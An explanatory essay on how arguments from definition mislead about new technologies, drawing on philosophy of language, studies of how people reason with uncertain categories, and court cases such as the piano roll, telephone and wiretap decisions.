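# When reasoning from definitions misleads about new technologies

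## What an argument from definition is and where it can go wrong

An argument from definition places a thing in a category and concludes that the thing has the properties of that category. People often reason this way, usually without harm. For example, they conclude that the animal in the field eats grass because it is a horse. They also reason this way about new technologies, with which nobody has much experience. They argue that a piano roll is not a copy of the sheet music, so its maker owes the composer nothing, or that an AI system is a tool, so it does only what somebody uses it to do. Some arguments of this kind have held up well and others have failed badly, even though the two can look the same in writing.

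With K for the category and P for the property, the form is:

- Every K has P.
- This thing is a K.
- So this thing has P.

Such an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "Every telephone is connected to a wire; a mobile phone is a telephone; so a mobile phone is connected to a wire" is valid but unsound. Its first premise is false, though it was a safe generalisation for most of a century.

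Validity alone gives no information about the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and reasoning, explains this in terms of probability in *The Parable of Hemlock* (2008). An observation is evidence for a claim only if the observation is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The telephone argument is valid whether or not mobile phones have wires, so noticing its validity should not change anyone's opinion about mobile phones. Logic is still useful because people do not see all the consequences of what they already accept. The rules of arithmetic determine whether 29,384,209 is prime, but someone who accepts them may still have to do the calculation to find out.

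### What kind of definition stands behind the premise

A claim of the form "Every K has P" usually rests on a definition, and how strongly the definition supports it depends on where the definition came from.

A stipulated definition is one that someone chooses to adopt. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives the example of agreeing to call a man "tall" if and only if he is at least 1.835 metres tall. Nobody can refute this definition or learn anything about men from it. A dictionary definition reports how people have used a word. *Disputing Definitions* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes dictionary editors as historians of usage rather than legislators. Their entry for "money" is good evidence of what speakers have meant by the word, but very poor evidence of what a new payment system will do.

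Scientific definitions can support predictions when a well-tested theory backs them. Chemists could once have defined gold by the lines in its spectrum, but today they define it by its atomic number because theory connects that number with how the metal behaves. This lets them predict how a fresh sample will behave, but the support for the prediction comes from the theory and the experiments behind it, and scientists revise both. A speaker who simply stipulates a definition has no such support for expecting it to predict things.

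### The dilemma

Suppose someone says that every K has P by definition. P might be a membership condition, which a thing must meet to count as a K, or a typical feature, which past Ks had but the definition does not require. The argument has a different problem in each case.

If P is a condition for being a K, we have to check that a thing has P before calling it a K, so we learn nothing new by concluding that it has P. John Stuart Mill made a similar complaint about syllogisms in general. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he argued that anyone who says all men are mortal has already said that Socrates is mortal, so the premise assumes the point at issue. Mill made a related point about properties that are part of a word's meaning. Older philosophers had held that one cannot conceive of a man without rationality. Mill answered that this is true only in the sense that we would not call a being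 without rationality a man, though such a being might still exist.

Yet people do seem to learn things by syllogism. When Mill wrote, the Duke of Wellington was still alive, and everyone was confident that he would die. Mill traced that confidence to earlier deaths. In his view, "All men are mortal" is a record of those deaths and of what people inferred from them, so citing it as the source of one's knowledge is like citing one's own notebook. Mill still thought general premises were worth stating, because doing so can bring counterexamples to mind. A Roman who had lived under several good emperors might expect Commodus to be just too, but he would remember Nero if he had to assert that all Roman emperors were just.

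If P is a typical feature of Ks, the conclusion is informative. But "every K has P" is then an empirical generalisation. It is only as well supported as the cases it is based on, and a new case can prove it false.

The words "by definition" make it easy to miss that one has to choose between reading P as a membership condition, which gives certainty, and reading it as a typical feature, which gives information. People want both, but no single reading supplies both. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a definition there can have consequences that take centuries to work out. A mathematics student commenting on one of Yudkowsky's essays pointed out that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the definition of the integers and is hardly trivial, so "no news" is too strong for such cases. This exception is less help with a piano roll, because the open questions there are about a thing that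 somebody built and what people will do with it, and deduction from the word "copy" cannot answer them.

### Socrates, the hemlock and the antidote

Yudkowsky's *The Parable of Hemlock* shows how a classic syllogism can fail. A philosophy student watches Socrates raise a cup of hemlock and tells a bystander that Socrates will die. The student calls this a logical certainty because all men are mortal by definition. When Socrates drinks and nothing happens, the student says it is also logically certain that Socrates is not a man.

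The student has protected the premise by making mortality part of the definition of "man", but as a result he can no longer tell who is a man. Greek speech, red blood, and even human DNA would not establish that Socrates is one, because none of these is the same thing as mortality, so the student would have to see Socrates die first.

A better way to predict what the hemlock will do to Socrates is the ordinary one of looking at what it did to similar people. He talks, wears clothes and uses tools, like the last thirty people who drank hemlock, and they all fell over, so he probably will too. In *Arguing "By Definition"* (2008), Yudkowsky then supposes that somebody saw Socrates out in the fields with herbalists who seemed to be preparing an antidote. Arguing about whether Socrates is human no longer helps, because everyone agrees that he is and it doesn't settle what the hemlock will do to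 him. That depends on whether the antidote stops coniine, the alkaloid in hemlock that paralyses the muscles until the drinker suffocates. The effect of coniine on Socrates's body is the deciding property, the one that makes the conclusion true or false whatever anybody calls him.

The student who answers "but he is human, and humans are mortal by definition" is insisting on the prediction one would make knowing only that Socrates is human. In terms of probability, the student keeps quoting the chance of death given that the drinker is human, when the relevant probability is the chance of death given that the drinker is human and has taken an antidote. Yudkowsky compares this to maintaining that a fair coin has a 50% chance of showing heads after seeing that it landed heads.

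Some oddities would not change the forecast. Having nine fingers would make Socrates an unusual human, but losing a finger does not alter the rest of one's biochemistry. The antidote matters because it interferes with the process by which the poison killed the other thirty.

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call a case out of distribution when it is unlike the cases from which someone formed a rule, a concept or a model. Socrates's case is out of distribution because he has taken an antidote and none of the thirty earlier drinkers had. Their deaths, however regular, are therefore weak evidence about what will happen to him. The rule may have been formed carefully and been right in every earlier case. New technologies produce many cases like this because engineers combine features that had never occurred together before, and a category is useful for prediction only while the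 properties behind it continue to occur together.

### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle who moved to Oxford in 1939, gave a reason to question the second premise, "this thing is a K". In "Verifiability" (1945), he argued that most empirical concepts have open texture, meaning that no definition settles in advance every case that may arise. His original German term meant the porosity of concepts, and his colleague William Kneale supplied the English phrase, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022).

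Waismann imagines someone who says that there is a cat next door, then goes in, sees it, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Was it a cat with extraordinary properties, or a new species? People learn the word "cat" without having to decide whether it applies to an animal that comes back to life. According to Shapiro and Roberts, neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the animal determine an answer.

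Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but giving a height in metres makes it precise enough for most purposes. Open texture can't be fixed in advance, because nobody knows where the next gap in a word's meaning will appear. The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives an example that technology has since made real. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, and speakers could take that for granted. Once medicine can separate the two roles, it is fruitless to ask which woman is the "real" mother.

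Speakers can then settle on one use, let the word carry more than one sense, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Any of these works for communication, but each is a decision about a word and does not guarantee that the features that used to go with the word are still present. If a legislature decides that the woman who gives birth is the mother, that does not make her the child's genetic relative.

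Many philosophers would exempt natural kinds, such as gold or water, from this. They think a word like "gold" refers to whatever underlying nature the samples share, and that scientists will eventually find out which new cases qualify. Waismann deliberately used gold in his example of a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but also gave off a new sort of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they observe that people classify for different purposes, so a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce while a botanist groups them with oranges. The exemption would help little with technologies anyway, because "copy", "money" and "tool" name things people make and use, and it is hard to see how laboratory work could discover a hidden nature in them.

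*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025), which traces the idea of open texture back to Wittgenstein, argues that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction matters when someone asks whether a new device is a K. Sometimes the meaning of the word is unsettled, but sometimes the meaning is clear and nobody knows enough about the device yet, in which case the remedy is to examine the device.

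Lawyers took up the term "open texture" through the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and open texture has lately become a problem for engineers too. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes training legal AI systems on law that a computer can formally verify, but acknowledges that there may be no uniquely correct way to formalise arguments about open-textured questions. A checker could still confirm that legal reasoning addresses every required factor and that each deductive step follows. These checks test the argument's validity but don't settle how the case should be classified.

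### When "by definition" is a fair thing to say

Yudkowsky thinks that, outside mathematics, the phrase "by definition" is among the most alarming signs of a bad argument. He says people use it when someone has doubted an inference, not for undisputed claims such as Hinduism being a religion. He bases this on thirteen years of noticing the phrase and gives no count. He acknowledges having seen correct uses, the first by the physicist Richard Feynman.

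People often say "by definition" because an opponent is ignoring something. If a firm books a payment as a loan but promises that nobody will ever have to repay it, a critic can rightly object that a loan, by definition, has to be repaid. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave an example from software development, where teams use "velocity" for the estimated size of the work they finished in the last round. Newcomers ask how much they should lower the velocity when a colleague goes on holiday, and the reader tells them that velocity is, by definition, something a team observes and does not set.

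The reply is good, and it fits the dilemma. In both cases, the parties already agree that P is a condition for membership in the category, and the speaker is asking them to check for it. The loan argument reasons from the absence of P: every K has P, this thing lacks P, so it is not a K. Neither argument uses the category to predict a property that nobody has looked for, which is the use Yudkowsky warns about.

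### Three places of failure

An argument from definition can fail because its general premise is false. With new technologies, the premise has often been true of every case anyone had seen, so the mistake was a reasonable one.

An argument from definition can fail because it is unclear whether the word applies to the thing. More facts about the thing may not settle this, as they don't in the case of the two mothers. Anyone who insists on an answer should then give a reason for extending the word one way rather than the other.

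An argument can also seem valid only because a word changes its sense midway, which is called equivocation. Mill listed it first among his fallacies of confusion, and described it as having evidence, but evidence for a different point. *Disputing Definitions* describes two men arguing over whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience of hearing. The dictionary lists both senses, and the men agree about everything that happens in the forest. Combining their senses in one argument leads to an absurd conclusion: every sound is a sensation in somebody; the falling tree makes a sound; so somebody was there. Each premise is true in the sense its speaker had in mind, but if "sound" is replaced with "sensation" in the first premise and "vibration" in the second, the premises no longer connect.

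In harder cases, people move from a category's membership conditions to its typical features without support from a dictionary. Yudkowsky's example is the claim that atheism is by definition a religion because it answers a theological question. It may well be one by that thin definition. But people who make this claim generally want to conclude something about faith or dogma, which are features of familiar religions that the definition doesn't include.

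## Why a category predicts less when a new kind of thing arrives

People can say a good deal about a horse they have never seen, including what it eats and roughly how long it will live. This is possible because horses have a common ancestry and similar bodies, which cause the same properties to occur together. If a new technology shares a category's name but lacks whatever made the earlier members alike, people can infer much less about it from the name.

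### Why the members of a category resemble each other

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked in "Natural Kinds" (1969) why people's guesses from one case to the next are right as often as they are. Part of his answer was that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection shaped it. Creatures that grouped things badly would guess wrong about food and danger, so fewer would survive to reproduce. This gives some reason to trust how people group plants and animals, but less reason to trust how they group machines, which their distant ancestors never had to sort.

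Quine also thought science improves on this inborn sense of similarity. A whale looks like a fish, but its anatomy and ancestry are better guides to how it lives. In a mature science, he argued, researchers can stop talking about similarity and directly describe what things are made of and how they work.

Another philosopher, Richard Boyd, proposed an explanation for why properties cluster. On his view, a kind such as a biological species is a group of properties that tend to occur together, either because some make the others more likely or because a common mechanism maintains them all. In a species, the mechanisms include interbreeding and shared descent. Boyd called these groups homeostatic property clusters, after the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. There is no single property that every member must have, so a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger.

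*Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) describes the Classical Theory, which says that most concepts consist of necessary and sufficient conditions. Its example is "bachelor", which might consist of being unmarried, male and an adult. If bachelors also ate more takeaway meals than other men, that would be only a typical feature. If they did so because many of them live alone, the prediction that a bachelor eats more takeaway would fail for one who lives with his parents.

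Boyd's account also suggests that a prediction is safe only where the same mechanism operates. Shapiro and Roberts point out that biology studies only creatures on this planet, or at least creatures with a similar evolutionary history. Facts about mammals would be a poor guide to an animal from another planet, even if it had fur and produced milk.

Technologies in the same category resemble one another for both physical and social reasons. Cameras were alike for decades because they all used film, but also because manufacturers copied each other and customers expected certain controls. Evolution rarely replaces a horse's digestive system and leaves the rest of the horse unchanged, but engineers routinely make changes of this kind to products, and they often keep the outside familiar so that people will know how to use it.

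### What a rate of 98% can tell us

A formula makes it easier to see what goes wrong. Let K be the category, H the property someone wants to predict, and m a mechanism that a member of K might have. If each member has exactly one of the possible mechanisms, then

P(H|K) = Σ P(H|m) · P(m|K)

To find the chance that a K has H, we multiply the chance that a thing with a given mechanism has H by the share of Ks with that mechanism, then add up the results for all the mechanisms. This follows from the law of total probability if we assume that, once we know a thing's mechanism, learning that it is a K doesn't change the chance that it has H.

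Suppose a pedestrian wants to know whether they would hear a car coming up behind them at walking pace. The figures here are invented. Of every 1,000 cars in town, 975 have combustion engines, and pedestrians hear all of those. The other 25 are electric, and pedestrians hear one in five of them. So

P(heard | car) = 1 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.98

A pedestrian who reasons "it's a car, so I'll hear it" will be right 98% of the time. But if the pedestrian knows that this particular car is electric, the weights for it change from 0.975 and 0.025 to 0 and 1, and the chance of hearing it is 20%. The 98% figure is still true of the town's cars in general.

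The pedestrian could not have worked out the 20% from the 98%. The overall rate would also be 98% if 980 of the cars had audible engines and the other 20 were electric and silent, or if people heard 98% of the cars of each type. The chance of hearing an electric car is zero in the first case and 98% in the second.

Before the town had any electric cars, their share was zero, so the chance of hearing one contributed nothing to the overall rate. If people heard 98% of the cars then, a million more observations would have made that figure more precise, but only for cars with combustion engines. To learn about electric cars, someone would have had to listen to one or find out which part of a car makes the noise.

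The category can also lose predictive value gradually. If half the town's cars become electric, the chance of hearing a car falls to 0.5 + 0.1, or 60%, even though the definition of "car" hasn't changed.

Some predictions from a category still hold when a new member lacks one of the usual mechanisms. At higher speeds, much of a car's noise comes from its tyres, even if the car is electric, so experience with earlier cars predicts an electric car's noise better on a fast road than in a car park. Electric cars also still need somewhere to park and can still injure pedestrians. We have to consider each property separately because different mechanisms may produce them. Regulators in the European Union and the United States eventually required electric cars to make an artificial sound at low speed, which restored the old property by adding a new mechanism.

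### The druids and the aeroplane

In the car example, everyone agrees on what to call the new thing. The philosopher Mark Wilson, in "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), told a story in which what people call the new thing depends on an accident. The druids on an isolated island have never seen an aeroplane. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, retells the story with a druid named Edwin, whose language has the word "ave". On the island, all the birds fly and nothing else does. Edwin believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive, and he has never had to decide whether "ave" means a bird or a flying thing.

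If Edwin first sees an aeroplane in the air, he calls it an ave. When it lands and he sees it up close, he concludes that some aves are not alive. But if he first sees one on the ground, he doesn't call it an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that some things other than aves can fly. Either way, he thinks he has used the word in the same sense all along. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* discusses another version, in which Edwin finds the aeroplane after it has crashed and, from a distance, takes it for a newly built house.

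Philosophers disagree about what this implies for the meaning of "ave". Jackman argues that Edwin's later use of the word helps determine what he meant by it before he saw the aeroplane, a view known as temporal externalism. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* rejects this view because it would require Edwin to have had an unconscious belief about aves that allowed for events he could not foresee. Wilson did not draw Jackman's conclusion either. He thought evidence about what a word covers should come from what people could reasonably extrapolate from the practice of the time.

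Edwin's predictions can go wrong whether or not he classes the aeroplane as an ave. While it is still overhead, he can argue that all aves are living things, that this is an ave, and that it is therefore alive. If he finds it on the ground, he can argue that only aves fly, that this is not an ave, and that it will therefore stay where it is. Both arguments are valid, and each relies on a belief that had never failed on the island, but both conclusions are false. Flying and being alive had always gone together there because only living birds could keep themselves in the air, but an aeroplane can do so with engines.

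An early label for a technology can come about in the same way, from whichever feature people noticed first. The label is good evidence about that feature, since Edwin's "ave" really does fly, but much weaker evidence about the others. People first knew radio as wireless telegraphy, a way to send messages between two stations. Strangers could listen in, which was a defect for that purpose. Broadcasting later depended on this property, and someone who thought of radio as a telegraph without wires would have had trouble predicting that use.

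Jackman also gives a real example, adapted from Wilson. Around 1820, naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a zebra in Kenya. A few years later, they named a different-looking zebra from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They then discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and that one gradually shades into the other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, Jackman says, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. The Kenyan zebras have striped feet and the Zimbabwean ones do not, so "Grant's zebra has striped feet" is true as the name is actually used but would have been false if the name had covered the whole species, even though the animals would have been the same. Knowing where a zebra comes from is more useful for predicting whether it has striped feet than knowing what it is called.

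Wilson returned to the subject in a later book, *Wandering Significance*. Brandom (2007), in *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages*, explains that book's treatment of hardness. People test hardness by squeezing rubber, scratching ceramics or striking metal, and the tests do not always agree. For a material between brittle and soft, the result can depend on whether the tester extended the methods for brittle things or those for soft things. Hardness is still a real and useful concept, but there may be no plain fact about which of two such samples is harder.

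Another of the book's examples is weight, a word that covers an object's mass, the pull of gravity on it, and the effort it takes to move it relative to its surroundings. On the ground, these go together closely enough that most people never need to separate them. They no longer go together in orbit, where a wrench floating beside an astronaut seems to weigh nothing even though it has all of its mass and the Earth still pulls on it strongly. An astronaut who concluded from "weightless" that the wrench couldn't hurt anyone would be wrong, because the force of a blow depends on mass and speed.

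### Predicting from one category at a time

We can guard against a misleading first label by keeping several categories in mind and weighing each by how likely it is. Murphy, Chen and Ross, in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, give the example of a passing car that is probably a Nissan but might be a Hyundai. To estimate the chance that it runs on diesel, we should multiply the share of Nissans that run on diesel by the chance that the car is a Nissan, do the same for Hyundai, and add the two results. They call this bet-hedging. It has the same form as the sum over mechanisms, with categories in place of mechanisms.

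The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross found in 1994 that when people are unsure which category an object belongs to, they generally ignore the less likely one when making predictions. Their predictions stayed the same when the researchers changed that category's properties. In *Category-based predictions*, Ross and Murphy then used short stories that mentioned two possible identities for an object. People based their predictions on only one of the two, even when the researchers emphasised the uncertainty.

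The early studies offered only indirect evidence of single-category reasoning, because they inferred it from the absence of an effect. In *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, Murphy and Ross introduced a method that can classify each answer separately. Participants looked at coloured shapes that several children had supposedly made with a drawing program. Federico had drawn seven squares and Cyrus had drawn four. Participants were then told of a new square and asked which child had probably drawn it, how likely that was, and what colour it would be. Federico was the most likely artist, and his squares favoured one colour by four to three, but counting both children's squares put the other colour ahead.

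Only 30% of the answers gave the colour that was most common overall. Of the 47 participants, 22 consistently predicted from one child's drawings and only 7 consistently used both children's. Yet they put the chance that Federico was the artist at about 65%, so they must have noticed that Cyrus drew squares too, but they ignored that uncertainty when they predicted the colour. Someone arguing about a new device does the same thing when they concede that it may not be a K and then reason as if it certainly were.

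A small change in the questions helped a lot. When Murphy and Ross asked for a probability for every child, not just the most likely one, 87% of the answers used both categories. That comparison was between separate experiments, so Murphy, Chen and Ross repeated it with 48 people randomly assigned to one of the two sets of questions. The effect was smaller but still large, with both categories used in 34% of answers to the usual questions and 69% when participants had to write down every probability.

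Telling people the probabilities did not have this effect. In one experiment, participants read, for example, that a figure was 67% likely to be by one child and 33% likely to be by another. They used both categories in 32% of their answers, compared with 47% for the usual questions. With 15 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Murphy and colleagues think that working out a probability for oneself keeps the second category in mind, while someone who only reads it considers only the more likely one.

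Many participants relied on one category even when they had no reason to prefer it. When two children were equally likely, only 48% of answers used both. When the researchers printed one child's drawings above the other's, 14 of the 16 participants favoured the child on top. About half of the predictions in this experiment followed whichever child the participant had arbitrarily picked, which is hard to reconcile with some psychologists' suggestion that people ignore the categories in these displays.

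Some answers that looked like bet-hedging were errors. In a control version where the second child's drawings could not have supported the answer, participants still gave it 12% of the time. After adjusting for such errors, Murphy and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of answers really combined the categories. The groups were small and the task was artificial, so the fraction may differ for engineers or judges. But the basic pattern has appeared with both stories and drawings.

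Bet-hedging is also limited when a technology is new, because people can only weigh the categories they have thought of. Edwin could give a 65% chance to "bird" and a 35% chance to "house", combine them perfectly, and still not have considered a machine with engines.

### A camera or a scanner

Digital cameras presented consumers with a real case of this kind. When Moreau, Markman and Lehmann (2001) ran the experiments in *“What Is It?” Categorization Flexibility and Consumers’ Responses to Really New Products*, none of the 40 students in a preliminary test had seen or used one. They made two advertisements for an imaginary model, the DX-250, with the same picture and main text. The headline and slogan likened the product to a camera in one advertisement and to a scanner in the other.

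In the main experiment, 128 students saw both advertisements in random order, with 45 seconds each time to think about the product. To find out how the students classified it, the researchers asked them to mark on a plan of an electronics shop where they would look for it first. Some did this after one advertisement and the others after both.

Among students who had seen only one advertisement, 74% of those who saw the camera version chose the camera department, compared with 32% of those who saw the scanner version. The order still mattered among students who had seen both, although they all had the same information. Of those who saw the camera version first, 59% chose the camera department, compared with 35% of those who saw it second.

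The students also chose which of three photographs of a flowering tree best matched the picture quality they expected. The researchers scored the blurriest as 1 and the sharpest as 3. Among students who had seen both advertisements before classifying the product, those who chose the camera department expected better pictures than those who chose the computer department, with averages of 1.79 and 1.41. Students who expected better pictures also liked the product more.

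The evidence is stronger for the first step than for the second. The researchers randomized which label each student saw first, so the label must have caused the difference in where students looked for the product. But the students chose the department themselves, and some may have marked the camera department because they already expected sharp pictures. The link between classification and expected quality is therefore only a correlation.

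In a second experiment, with 83 students, the advertisements explained that the DX-250 took pictures like a camera and processed them like a scanner. Among students who classified it after one advertisement and gave their expectations after both, the link between classification and expectations disappeared, with averages of 1.55 and 1.50. Moreau and colleagues conclude that explaining the comparisons helped people use both categories.

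That may be right, but the rest of the experiment supports it less. Students who classified the product after seeing both advertisements still differed widely in what they expected (2.00 against 1.21). The order of the advertisements also affected their classification about as much as before. The camera department was chosen by 57% of those who saw the camera version first and 31% of those who saw it second. This gap was no longer statistically significant, but the sample was smaller.

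How sharp the pictures would be depended on things like the camera's lens and sensor resolution, and neither advertisement gave figures for these. A student who knew them could have made a better prediction without deciding which department the camera belonged in.

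## Courts applying old legal words to new machines

When a judge classifies a machine, the decision changes what people may do with it, even though the machine works as it did before. After the United States Supreme Court ruled that piano rolls were not copies of sheet music, companies could keep selling them without paying the composer.

Legal arguments from definition fail in a different way from predictions. "Every telephone is connected to a wire" stopped being true when engineers built mobile phones. "Nobody may sell copies without the owner's permission" cannot become false in that way, because a legislature made it the law. But a judge may apply the rule to a machine where the legislature's reason for it is absent, or refuse to apply it where that reason is present.

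This happens because legislators usually write rules about features that are easy to recognise, not directly about the harm they want to prevent. Such a rule works well as long as things with the feature nearly always cause the harm and other things rarely do. But a new machine can have the feature without causing the harm, or cause the harm without having the feature. Judged by the rule's purpose, a literal reading wrongly includes the first kind of machine and wrongly excludes the second.

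British law on steam engines shows how an old legal word can wrongly include a new machine. From 1865, anyone driving a locomotive on a public road had to keep to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns, and have someone walk in front. Members of Parliament had in mind heavy traction engines, which frightened horses and damaged roads. In 1881, judges held that a steam-powered tricycle was also a locomotive, and the first motor cars later came under the same rules. Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896.

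### Vehicles in the park

The best-known discussion of this problem is an exchange between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Hart imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly applies to cars, but it is less clear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or aeroplanes. Hart thought that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of cases where it is unclear whether the word applies. In the penumbra, a judge cannot deduce the answer from the rule and has to decide on other grounds, such as the rule's purpose.

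In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart connected this with open texture. People who ban vehicles from a park are thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and have decided that peace and quiet matters more than letting people drive them there. If nobody has thought of a child's electric toy car, they have not decided whether quiet also matters more than letting children use one. When one turns up, somebody has to make that choice for the first time, and they can't make it by studying the word "vehicle".

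Fuller replied that even a word's core meaning depends on the rule's purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who has nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The rule was meant for the second man, even though only the passenger was asleep.

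Someone can accept all this and still think the town council, not a judge, should make the exception for the truck. Hart and Fuller disagreed about how judges read rules, but both their examples leave open who should change a rule that no longer fits.

### The telephone as a telegraph

In 1869, Parliament gave the Postmaster General a monopoly on sending telegrams within the United Kingdom. The state was buying out the private telegraph companies at great expense and did not want new ones to take its business. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone seven years later, and by 1879 the Edison Telephone Company was running exchanges in London. The government sued the company in *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company* (1880).

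Parliament had defined a telegraph to include any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by electric signals. The company argued that a telegraph sends signals, which a clerk has to interpret, while a telephone carries the speaker's own voice. The judges disagreed because only an electric current travels along the wire, and the receiver uses it to produce a new sound, so a telephone communicates by electric signals. They accepted that nobody in Parliament could have been thinking of telephones in 1869, but thought the members had chosen words wide enough to cover later inventions.

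The judges included the telephone because it really had a property closely tied to the purpose of the monopoly. Someone who can telephone a message doesn't need to pay for a telegram. If the monopoly was meant to protect the state's revenue, the classification was right.

The classification also gave the Post Office control of an industry it had not built. The Post Office licensed telephone companies in return for 10% of their receipts and at first confined each to a limited area. It lifted the area limits in 1884, began taking over the long-distance lines in 1896, and took over nearly the whole system at the start of 1912. Nobody reversed the classification, and the monopoly lasted until the 1980s. The monopoly may well have been bad for telephone users, but that is an objection to the monopoly itself, and a better definition of "telegraph" would not have answered it.

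### The piano roll

The publisher White-Smith owned the copyright in two songs by Adam Geibel, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". The Apollo company sold player pianos and the perforated paper rolls that made them play these songs. As a roll moved through the mechanism, its holes let in air, which sounded the corresponding notes. The business was already large when the publisher sued. Justice William Day wrote in *White-Smith Music Pub. Co. v. Apollo Co* (1908) that Americans were using at least 70,000 of these instruments in 1902 and that manufacturers made at least a million rolls that year.

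Congress had given composers the exclusive right to copy their work but had not defined a copy. Day, writing for the Supreme Court, began with the premise that copyright exists only where a statute creates it. The statute required publishers to deposit two copies with the Librarian of Congress and print a notice on a visible part of each copy, and it required infringers to give up every sheet. Day inferred from these rules that Congress had been dealing with tangible things that people could see.

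Expert witnesses had offered several definitions of a copy of a musical composition, and Day preferred "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". He decided the case by applying that definition to the evidence. Some witnesses thought that someone with great skill and patience might read a roll as music, but most of the testimony was that even the people who made rolls could not. Day concluded that a roll was part of a machine and not a copy.

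When tunes were sold mainly as printed notes, nobody had any use for a copy they could not read, so readability and the ability to reproduce the tune went together. A player piano, however, reproduces the tune from a sheet that nobody can read. Day treated readability as a requirement for being a copy, but it could equally have been a typical feature of the copies people had made so far. We cannot tell which from the word "copy".

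Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the result gave copyright too little scope. He wrote that a composer has invented an arrangement of sounds, so one would expect the law to protect it against anything that can reproduce that arrangement. On principle, he thought, a device that did so mechanically should count as a copy. This is a functional test, which classifies a thing by what it does or how people use it, not by its form. Holmes still voted with the others because earlier decisions in America and England had held otherwise. He thought that if the statute was too narrow, Congress should change it.

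Congress did so a year later, in the Copyright Act of 1909, but it limited copyright owners' control over rolls. The Aeolian Company, the largest maker of player pianos, had encouraged the lawsuit and had secretly signed contracts with publishers for the exclusive right to make rolls of their music. If White-Smith had won, Aeolian could have shut out its competitors. Under the Act, once a copyright owner had let one company make a mechanical reproduction, any other company could do the same for 2 cents a copy, an arrangement the Supreme Court could not have created by deciding what "copy" meant.

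Composers had waited a year for their 2 cents, but the general definition of a copy took nearly seventy years to change. In the 1970s, lawyers were still asking whether a program that only a computer could read counted as a copy. Congress answered them in the Copyright Act of 1976, which took effect in 1978 and defined copies as objects from which people can perceive a work either directly or with the aid of a machine.

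Lind and Holz (2026), in *From Player Piano to Generative AI*, argue that courts left recorded performances poorly protected and made piracy easier by treating piano rolls and records as mere machinery. Congress shares the blame, since it revised the law in 1909 but did not give recordings their own copyright until 1972.

### The telephone tap

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. When Congress proposed it in 1789, officials who wanted to know about someone's private dealings usually had to enter the person's house or take their papers. Once people began discussing those dealings by telephone, officials could listen by tapping the wires in the street.

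Roy Olmstead ran a large business smuggling alcohol into Seattle during Prohibition. Federal agents tapped his group's telephone lines for months, outside their homes and in the basement of an office building. In *Olmstead v United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was neither a search nor a seizure. Chief Justice William Taft reasoned that the agents had only listened, without entering anyone's home or office or taking anything tangible, and that the telephone wires outside a house were no more part of it than the roads were. He added that Congress could ban wiretap evidence.

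Justice Louis Brandeis answered that the framers of the amendment had dealt with the kinds of intrusion they knew. The Court already required a warrant for opening a sealed letter, and a tap reveals more than a letter, because agents hear everyone on the line, whatever they talk about. Brandeis predicted that governments would one day be able to reproduce people's papers in court without taking them out of a drawer.

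Congress restricted the interception and disclosure of calls in 1934, and in 1937 the Court relied on that law to keep wiretap evidence out of federal trials. But for other listening devices, constitutionality still depended on physical entry. In 1942, the Court allowed agents to listen to the next office with a device held against the wall. In 1961, it ruled against police who had pushed a microphone through a shared wall until it touched a heating duct, although the people overheard had lost the same privacy in both cases.

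The Court gave up this approach in *Katz v United States* (1967), 39 years after *Olmstead*. FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone box that Charles Katz used for illegal betting. They had not entered the box, but the Court ruled that they needed a warrant because the amendment protects people, not places. Judges later adopted a test from Justice John Harlan's separate opinion. They ask whether the person expected privacy and whether society regards that expectation as reasonable. This test is closer to what Brandeis thought the amendment was for, but it is harder for police officers to apply in advance than a test of physical entry.

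### The stolen aeroplane

In 1919, Congress made it a federal crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across a state line, because a thief with a car could quickly get beyond the reach of the local police. The law covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". William McBoyle took a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, and a federal court sentenced him to three years in prison.

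Holmes wrote the Supreme Court's unanimous opinion overturning the conviction in *McBoyle v United States* (1931). He accepted that "vehicle" can mean something that travels through the air, but said that in everyday speech it suggests something that moves on land, as everything on the list did. Aeroplanes were well known in 1919, yet nobody had mentioned them in the debates. Holmes thought that a criminal law should give fair warning in language that ordinary people understand, even though a thief is unlikely to read the statute first. Congress added aircraft to the law in 1945.

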